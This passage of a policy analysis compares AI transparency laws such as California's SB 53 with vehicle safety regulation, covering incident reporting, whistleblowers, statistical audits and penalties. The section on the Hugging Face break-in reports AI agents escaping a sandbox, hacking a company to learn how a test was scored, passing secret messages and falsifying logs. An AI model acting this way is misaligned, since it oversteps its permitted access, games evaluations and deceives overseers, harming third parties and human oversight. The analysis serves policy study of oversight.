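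### The argument over verification in SB 53

California has adopted none of these remedies for SB 53, and the law's critics and defenders disagree about how much that matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without required outside checks, the state will enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases". A company would probably get away with describing a weak test in flattering terms, although inventing a test result would be risky because many employees would know.

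The organisation adds that verification would achieve little without minimum standards. SB 53 would let a company write a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. An auditor could then truthfully confirm that the company had followed that framework. The organisation wants a federal law to include third-party verification, standards set by government agencies, and emergency powers. It described New York's original RAISE Act as a better model, but the 2026 amendment has since removed much of what the organisation admired.

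In the Carnegie study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 as a source of evidence that later laws can build on. They accept that it should not be the final word and that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

The two sides are partly judging the law for different purposes. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks whether it would be adequate as a national standard, which Congress might leave unchanged for decades, whereas California's legislature can amend its own law every year. But even if the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence, as its defenders say, a summary that nobody has checked is weak evidence for designing the next law. A modest first step would be to audit a random sample of reports, which would show lawmakers how far they can trust the rest.

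Newsom's panel supported outside checks eight days after the Carnegie study appeared. It recommended independent testing that would continue through deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Whistleblowers

Until California requires audits, a developer's own staff are the people most likely to know that a report is false. LawAI distinguishes two ways SB 53 protects them from retaliation.

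Any employee may report a violation of the law. For example, an engineer might discover that a transparency report gives test results for a different version of the model. If she reasonably believes that the report is materially misleading, she can tell the attorney general or another government agency, and the company may not punish her for it. She doesn't have to work on safety or show that anyone has been harmed.

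Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" may also report dangers that involve no violation of the law. This is a smaller group, and it is unclear how many people it includes. They must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, so the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, applies here too. This ground would not protect an employee who expects a model to contribute to 20 deaths, or a sales manager who expects it to contribute to thousands but has no responsibility for safety risks.

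The San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as every employee, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed both who was protected and which problems they could report. When the newspaper asked Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to explain the changes, he said he could not recall the details.

The newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws goes too far in listing SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. LawAI's reading fits the statute better, because a catastrophic risk is by definition a possible future event, and an employee can report a misleading document on the day the company publishes it. The protections have still been narrowed, especially for contractors, who often do the red-teaming and safety tests that a report describes.

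Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. This would be a good argument against protecting leaks to the press, but it is weaker against protecting a contractor who goes to the attorney general, since officials can keep a trade secret confidential.

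| Law | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and the general labour code | Employees | Violations of law; for certain safety staff, also dangers from catastrophic risk |
| New York, existing labour law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Covered employees | Violations of the Act and substantial public-safety risks arising from catastrophic AI risk |
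| US aviation, motor-vehicle and rail laws | Employees and contractors | Safety hazards and violations of law |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts the secure channel among the law's advances. The channel lets a company fix a problem quickly and makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them.

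The consequences of retaliation are mild for a company of this size. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000. An employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. But employees may risk losing equity as well as a salary. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told senators that departing staff stood to lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. SB 53 does not address such clawbacks, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

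Federal vehicle law protects whistleblowers and, unlike SB 53, can also reward them financially. A whistleblower whose information leads to large penalties against a carmaker can receive a share of them. In 2021, NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects. A payment like that can make up for a lost career.

Newsom's panel recommended extending California's protections to contractors and former employees. That would cover many of the people who test models for a developer, but perhaps not evaluators who are assigned by the state or work for a foreign government institute, since they might be neither employees nor contractors of the developer. LawAI points out that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection, even when they take part in a government investigation. If an evaluator told the attorney general that a developer's transparency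 report misdescribed the evaluator's tests, the developer could lawfully refuse to give that evaluator another model.

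## Checking reports against deployed behaviour

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests described in its safety report, but can learn only after release whether those tests predicted the system's behaviour. To check a prediction, an evaluator needs a claim specific enough to be wrong, a count of failures in real use, and a count of the occasions on which the system could have failed. The evaluator can then judge whether the observed failure rate exceeds the claimed rate by more than chance would explain. American vehicle regulators have collected failure counts since 2021, but they still lack much of the other information needed for this check.

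### Crash reports and miles driven

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires named companies that make or operate automated driving systems to report crashes. It also covers makers of "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began, even if the system handed control back a second before impact.

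NHTSA's crash-reporting deadlines have loosened since 2021. Companies initially had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update (NHTSA, 2021). A 2023 amendment gave them five days for less serious ones, according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, allows five days for any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Companies report lesser crashes of automated systems by the 15th of the following month, generally when the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the automated vehicle hit something.

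The five days start when the company has "notice" of a crash. Under the order, even an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice, so a company can't postpone its report by investigating first. The company can still leave out important facts, as Cruise did in 2023 after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

Crash counts are of little use for judging safety without the distance driven. An operator with 20 serious crashes in 10 million miles has a rate of two per million, while one with five in a million miles has a rate of five per million, despite having fewer crashes. NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish. Comparing correct rates can still mislead if one fleet drives in city centres and the other on quiet suburban roads. NHTSA also found errors in the counts, as companies had sometimes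 reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse.

H.R. 7390, the 2026 vehicle bill, would supply part of the missing denominator by requiring manufacturers to report each quarter how many miles their automated systems had driven. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, NHTSA would also set up a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository for crashes. The public could see the data, except for confidential business information.

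In other ways the repository would be weaker than the current order, which would no longer apply to automated vehicles. Manufacturers would have to report a crash within 30 days of it or 10 days of receiving notice of it, whichever was later. They would no longer have to report crashes that caused only minor property damage. The mileage requirement would expire after five years, and states couldn't require crash reports unless their rules were identical to the federal ones.

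The mileage would also be a total for each manufacturer, while the bill requires a safety case for each version of the driving system. Suppose a manufacturer predicted in the safety case for its June version that there would be one serious crash per five million miles. An outsider who knew only that the fleet drove 20 million miles that quarter couldn't check the prediction, because the previous version would have driven some of those miles.

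### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a fault that neither set of crash data would have revealed, because it had caused no crashes. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's robotaxis were stopping, or nearly stopping, and then driving on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), written by Waymo, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and after a car stopped for a school bus, the software could now wrongly calculate that the car was blocking the bus and should move. Because the release introduced this fault, even honestly reported tests of the previous version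 couldn't have revealed it.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by a media report, according to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had only that one incident, but it considered others highly likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

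Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. The company installed a software repair across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault. The investigation may have led Waymo to act sooner, but in the filing the company credits its own analysis.

The repair was probably not enough. The Austin school district counted 19 violations and said five came in November, after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it had a suitable fix (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request.

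One later failure had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A safety case that covered only the software would not have addressed the assistant's error.

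In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

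Waymo also says its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. This may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that January morning. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets. Violations per mile would be a poor measure, because most miles include no school bus. Waymo has said only that its cars have "thousands" of these encounters a week across the country, so the rate for Austin, where 19 violations were recorded, can't be calculated from that figure.

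### Which AI incidents developers must report

No AI law requires anything like the monthly crash report. The state laws require a report only after a critical safety incident, and California's definition, set out in a California State Assembly analysis, has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
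- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

Only the fourth part covers a warning sign that has not hurt anyone. Earlier drafts were broader. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that California's legislators narrowed the reporting requirement for hacking incidents to those that cause physical harm, while New York's bill, before its 2026 amendment, still covered incidents with only the potential for serious harm.

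| Jurisdiction | Reportable incidents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | The four kinds above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | A definition modelled on California's | 72 hours |
| Illinois | A definition modelled on California's | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

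CSIS describes the Californian and European incident-reporting deadlines as tiered by severity, but the tiers work differently. In California, the shorter deadline applies when danger is still imminent, and the developer reports it to whichever authority can act on it, such as the police. In the EU, the deadline depends on the type of harm, and signatories keep reporting until they have resolved the incident.

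A Californian incident report would be of limited use in checking a safety report. The developer must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to identify the model version or say whether the incident contradicts anything it has published. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't compare them with the safety reports.

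### The break-in at Hugging Face

State officials read California's definition as excluding the most serious AI incident of 2026. In June and July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to Diario TI. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI believed it had sealed them off from the internet.

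The test machines fetched software through an intermediary server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then combined further flaws with stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, and obtained information that could help them cheat on the test.

OpenAI was running many copies of the models as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal an answer key.

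Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. According to its incident report, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

Jonathan Snow, the homeland security deputy at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The first three parts of the definition don't cover the attack, because it injured nobody and caused no catastrophe.

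The fourth part is harder to judge. Falsifying logs looks like deceiving the developer to evade monitoring. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests meant to bring out deception probably doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A reasonable official could have found that it did, because hundreds of agents broke into a real company while hiding some of their activity. The statute sets no method for measuring the increase, so a developer that decides it was too small can choose not to file.

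State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill's text supports him fairly well, since it would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested. The EU code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches also seems to fit better than anything in SB 53, because it doesn't depend on physical injury.

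Even under a wider definition, it would have been unclear when a report was due. OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. It limited the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. Their work therefore can't show when OpenAI "discovered" the problem, which is when California's 15 days would begin. NHTSA's definition of notice would leave less room for argument, because the time would run from the first credible sign. California's attorney general has opened an investigation and can demand records that OpenAI didn't volunteer.

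Long delays can also leave victims uninformed. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Even if SB 53 had covered it, the law would have required OpenAI to report it to California, not to the website's owner. The amendments OpenAI has since proposed, as quoted by Engadget, wouldn't change that.

### Comparing a claimed rate with an observed one

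Incident reports concern single events, but many claims in a safety report are about rates. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives a harmful answer in at most one of every 100,000 conversations. If the developer relied only on tests with no failures, it would have needed about 300,000 trials to support this claim. After release, an auditor takes a random sample of one million conversations. If the true rate is exactly one in 100,000, the sample should contain about ten harmful answers.

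It won't contain exactly ten every time. When failures are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the chance of finding exactly *k* is

*P*(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

Adding the chances of getting a given number of cases and each larger number shows how surprising that result would be if the claim were true.

| Confirmed harmful answers in one million conversations | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
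|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 2 |
| 15 | About 1 in 12 |
| 20 | About 1 in 290 |
| 25 | About 1 in 20,000 |

Finding 15 cases would not justify an accusation, but 25 would be very hard to explain by chance and would suggest a true rate of roughly 1.6 to 3.7 per 100,000. This test needs a large sample. If the claim were true, the auditor would expect one case in a sample of 100,000, but would still find three or more in about one of every 12 such samples.

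Nobody can read a million conversations, so an automatic detector has to search them first. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 50,000, it will produce about 20 false alarms in a million conversations. If the developer's claim is exactly right and the detector catches every harmful answer, it will also flag the ten real cases, making about 30 flags in total. An auditor who compared those 30 flags with the expected ten would accuse an honest developer. People therefore have to review the flagged conversations and count only the confirmed cases.

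Reviewing flagged conversations doesn't uncover harmful answers that the detector misses. If the detector catches only half of them, the auditor should expect five confirmed cases under the developer's claim, not ten. Twelve confirmed cases would then be strong evidence against the claim, but an auditor who assumed a perfect detector would see nothing unusual. To estimate how many harmful answers the detector misses, the auditor can add known harmful examples to the sample and count how many it flags. This works better than reading a few thousand unflagged conversations, because harmful answers are too rare for a sample of that size to reveal the miss rate.

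The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If one person finds a way around the safeguards and uses it 20 times, the auditor has found one weakness, not 20. Counting affected accounts as well as conversations would reveal this kind of repetition.

Williams and colleagues have already compared predictions with behaviour in deployment in this way, and their estimate for GPT-5.4's calculator trick was clearly wrong even without a statistical test. But they chose the behaviours, made the predictions and counted the results themselves.

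### Proving that it is the same model

A mismatch between reported and deployed behaviour means little if the deployed model isn't the one in the report. The developer can identify the reported model with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. An auditor with access to the company's servers could calculate the hash of the model running there and compare the two. Some processors can also produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, so the auditor wouldn't have to visit every data centre.

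Companies often compress a model's weights so that it costs less to run. This changes the hash but may hardly affect the answers, so a different hash doesn't prove that a company has misled anyone. Someone then has to test whether the compressed model behaves like the original.

Outsiders can check whether two models match by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing the distributions of their answers. Irena Gao and colleagues, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), did this for commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. The method requires a trusted copy for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but the developer of a closed model would have to give the auditor a copy.

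A model whose weights match those in the report can still behave differently, because its behaviour also depends on its filters, its tools and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, which a hash of the weights would not have detected. A report should identify the whole configuration, and the company should keep a dated log of every change to it.

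### Testing again after each update

Waymo's August release shows why developers need to repeat old tests after an update, even when the update is meant to change something else. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Results from the company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

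A developer can keep a fixed set of tests for every claim in its safety report and run them before each update. This takes few resources, but the developer may gradually tune the model to pass those tests. The developer can also replay a fresh sample of recent conversations through the new version, as Williams and colleagues did, which is more likely to reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Releasing the update to 1% of users first limits the damage from problems both methods miss, although very rare failures may not appear at that stage.

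### Sampling private conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, so a regulator shouldn't collect a million conversations to check one number. The detector can run on the company's servers instead. Reviewers would see only the flagged conversations, with identifying details removed, and the regulator would receive the counts. In the example with 25 real cases and 20 false alarms, reviewers would read 45 of the million conversations.

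The developer could still cheat by choosing a favourable sample. To prevent this, it could first give the auditor a hash of the complete list of conversation numbers. The auditor would then supply a random number that determined which conversations to check. If the developer later removed unfavourable entries from the list, the hash would no longer match. The auditor would also need to compare the list with billing or traffic records, in case the developer had left conversations out from the start.

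Some existing privacy tools are better at showing how people commonly use a model than at finding rare failures. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, groups conversations by topic and summarizes them without staff reading the originals. It can show that many people use a model for homework. But it discards very small groups because they might identify someone, so it could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

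Sampling also misses some users altogether. Some business customers pay for a service where the developer keeps no record of their conversations, and the developer of an open-weight model never sees what people do with downloaded copies. A rate measured on a public chatbot may not hold for either group, so the published result should name the services it covers.

### Near misses and new reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The school-bus violations were near misses, and Waymo had no duty to report them under the Standing General Order. NHTSA says in the order that it will also consider incidents without a crash, but it learned of the violations from the press.

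Aviation has a better reporting system. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. People are more willing to admit errors to NASA because it doesn't enforce the rules.

An AI version could cover a model that reaches a system outside its permitted list, evades monitoring, or completes a dangerous task that it couldn't do according to its safety report, whether or not anyone is harmed. If such a rule had existed in May 2026, it might have required OpenAI to report the irregular activity before the attack on Hugging Face. The main drawback is the volume of reports. Models under test constantly try forbidden things, and an office that received every instance would struggle to find the important ones. Singer, Bateman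 and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the choices California must make in implementing SB 53. One solution would be to require individual reports when a model gets past a barrier, and monthly totals when the barrier holds.

Officials also need a rule for when a model's behaviour contradicts its report. SB 53 doesn't require a new transparency report when an unchanged model behaves worse than its developer reported. The EU code's duty to update a Model Report would cover this case, and a regulator could make that duty more precise with triggers like these (the figures are illustrative).

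| Finding | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Confirmed failures are at least double the claimed rate, and chance would produce so many less than once in 1,000 samples | Correct the figure within two weeks and reassess the risk |
| The model does something dangerous that the report said it could not do | Tell the regulator within 72 hours and issue a new report |
| An update moves a reported rate outside its stated range | Issue a new report before the update reaches all users |
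| The model in use does not match the reported configuration | Explain the difference, or restore the reported version |

The first trigger requires both conditions because in a large sample even a small excess can be statistically significant. If the claimed failure rate is one in 100,000, a sample of 100 million conversations should contain about 1,000 failures. Chance would produce 1,100 or more in only about one in 1,000 such samples, yet the true rate would be only about 10% above the claim, which hardly justifies a new report. In the sample of one million, the trigger would require at least 22 confirmed cases.

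A system may be causing harm while its developer writes a new report. According to the NHTSA recall notice, Waymo found in 2026 that its cars could drive into closed freeway construction zones at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair. An AI developer could similarly turn off web access, tighten a filter or limit a model to vetted customers until it has explained why the model's behaviour differs from the report.

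## Penalties and enforcement

A developer can break a reporting law by publishing no report, leaving out required information, stating something false, or failing to follow its own published framework. Anyone can notice a missing report, and readers can find omissions by comparing a report with the statute's requirements. Proving that a report is false, or that a company ignored its framework, usually requires internal records.

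### What each law punishes

California's SB 53 penalizes four kinds of breach by large frontier developers. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a developer is liable if it fails to publish "a compliant document", makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. A report with a required part missing counts as noncompliant. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

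SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish the seven basic items and forbids them to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for those that break these rules. The attorney general might still be able to sue violators under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets prosecutors treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A company that sincerely misread its own framework and skipped a required test would still have broken the law, although a court should set a lower penalty.

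New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, and Illinois's law uses the same reduced amounts. National Law Review reports that only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois law and that private parties cannot sue under it. Illinois also penalizes large developers that fail to get their annual audit.

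The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

| Breach | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
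| No report | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million if the developer lacks documentation the Act requires |
| Incomplete report | Same | Same | Same | Same, and also for an incomplete answer to the Commission |
| False report | Same, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same, with a similar exception | Same, with a similar exception | Same, for incorrect or misleading information supplied to the Commission |
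| Conduct that departs from the framework | Same | Same | Same, once frameworks become compulsory in 2028 | Only if the conduct also breaches the Act |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The EU treats the fourth breach differently because the code of practice is voluntary. A signatory that ignores its Safety and Security Framework has not automatically broken the law, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complied. The Commission would then have to prove that the company breached one of the Act's own duties, such as reducing systemic risk.

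### Cruise

Vehicle regulators have already punished a company for an incomplete safety report. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

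More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the whole event instead of describing it. Poor internet connections interfered with the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left it out too. The company also showed journalists footage that ended before the car began to pull over.

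The California DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the full video at the first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, with no end date. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were unsafe for public roads and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

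| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 settlement for failing to give complete information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, a corrective plan and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

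Under the last agreement, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met their conditions. Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and not found that staff set out to deceive regulators.

The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million. GM lost roughly $3 billion on Cruise in 2023, or about $2.1 million every six hours. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, several times what it paid the authorities.

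Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than being fined, because it could no longer sell driverless rides in its main city but still had to pay its engineers and maintain its cars. Within two days it had stopped driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A company can pay a fine and carry on, but to get a permit back, Cruise had to persuade officials who no longer trusted its account of events.

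GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The suspension was only one of the causes. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and the crash would have damaged Cruise even if the company had reported it fully.

The suspension also led Cruise to conduct an internal review. The transport engineer Steven Shladover writes in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that the review found serious problems with the company's safety culture and its dealings with officials. He adds that Cruise had no chief safety officer, unlike the other leading robotaxi companies.

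AI developers don't need a permit to release a model, so no state official can suspend one, as the California DMV did with Cruise. The closest equivalent is a rule in New York and Illinois that bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But according to National Law Review, the Illinois agency's penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A large developer could easily pay that and keep operating unless a court also ordered it to stop.

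### The UK's criminal offences

Prosecutors charged Cruise under a general federal law against falsifying records, but the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates offences specifically for safety information. A company authorized to put self-driving vehicles on the road commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to their safety, or withholds safety-relevant information it must provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine, or both. Prosecutors can also charge the individuals responsible for the company's safety information.

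The maximum prison sentence rises to 14 years if the false or missing information hid an increased risk of the kind of accident that then killed or seriously injured someone. If the Act had applied to Cruise, this more serious offence would probably not have covered its omission, because the woman was already hurt when the company failed to disclose that its car had dragged her. The offence would apply much better to a company that hid its cars' repeated failures to detect pedestrians before one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

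A company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. This defence covers an engineer's honest mistake and gives the company a reason to have someone check its figures before submitting them. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it is not yet known whether the offences will deter anyone.

California's SB 53 has no criminal penalty. A prison sentence would deter a manager at a company too large for a $1 million fine to matter much. But the UK offence of withholding information works only because the government can specify what a company must provide. SB 53 requires summaries without specifying their length, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer had criminally withheld a detail the law never required.

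### What a fine costs a large developer

For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a $1 million fine would be 0.005% of turnover. The maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of turnover | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, no disclosure statement for a year | $365,000 | 0.0018% | 10 minutes |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
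| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU maximum | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

Whether a fine deters depends on what the company gains by breaking the law and how likely it is to pay. If misreporting brings a gain *G*, the fine is *F* and the chance of having to pay it is *p*, then the fine outweighs the gain only when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose the developer finds an alarming test result shortly before a launch, and reporting it honestly would require two more weeks of work and cost $50 million in lost profit. Concealing the result would still be profitable if the company were certain to pay a single $1 million fine, but not if it had more than a one in 12 chance of paying the $600 million fine.

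The same $1 million may be enough to make the developer publish a report. The developer already does most of the work for its system card, so publishing adds little cost, and a missing report would be conspicuous. A small fixed fine therefore works best against breaches that save the company little money and are easy to spot. It works least well against hiding a test result, which can be worth a great deal to the company and is hard to detect.

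The comparison exaggerates the difference between California and the EU because $600 million is a maximum. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, so the fine for a late document would be far smaller. The calculation also leaves out losses beyond the fine. A developer caught lying about a dangerous result might lose customers and staff, and injured people could use the finding against it in court. These losses could easily exceed the fine, as they did for Cruise, but they too depend on someone discovering the lie.

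### Counting violations

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation but doesn't say how to count violations. Suppose a developer's framework requires an outside test before every release, and the developer releases three models without one and keeps each on sale for 100 days. A court could find one violation, because the developer made a single decision to drop the tests, and the maximum penalty would be $1 million. It could instead count one violation for each model, for a maximum of $3 million, or one for each day that each model was on sale, for a maximum of $300 million.

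The way violations are counted can greatly affect the maximum penalty. Under another California law, the Public Utilities Commission can treat each day of a continuing offence as a separate one, with a penalty of up to $100,000 a day. When the commission accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days, the company faced a penalty of up to $1.5 million, but it eventually paid less than a tenth of that.

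Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts have sometimes calculated the number of violations by counting the misleading messages a company sent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The court allowed $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. At the law's maximum of $2,500 per violation, the same number of violations would cost the illustrative developer $600 million, equal to the maximum EU fine.

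Violations are harder to count in an AI transparency report than in brochures, because the report is a single document on a website. Under SB 53, a court that counted the report as one violation could impose at most $1 million, while a court that counted one violation per reader could reach an absurdly large penalty. In New York and Illinois, the parties could also dispute when the $3 million maximum applies. A second false sentence in the same report might count as a later violation, or the higher maximum might apply only after a court had penalized the first.

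Lawmakers could specify in advance how to count violations. For a missing report, they could count each day and each model separately, which would give the company a reason to publish quickly. For a false statement, they could count one violation per report, so that the penalty didn't depend on how many people visited the page, and let the maximum penalty rise with the company's turnover.

### The enforcement record

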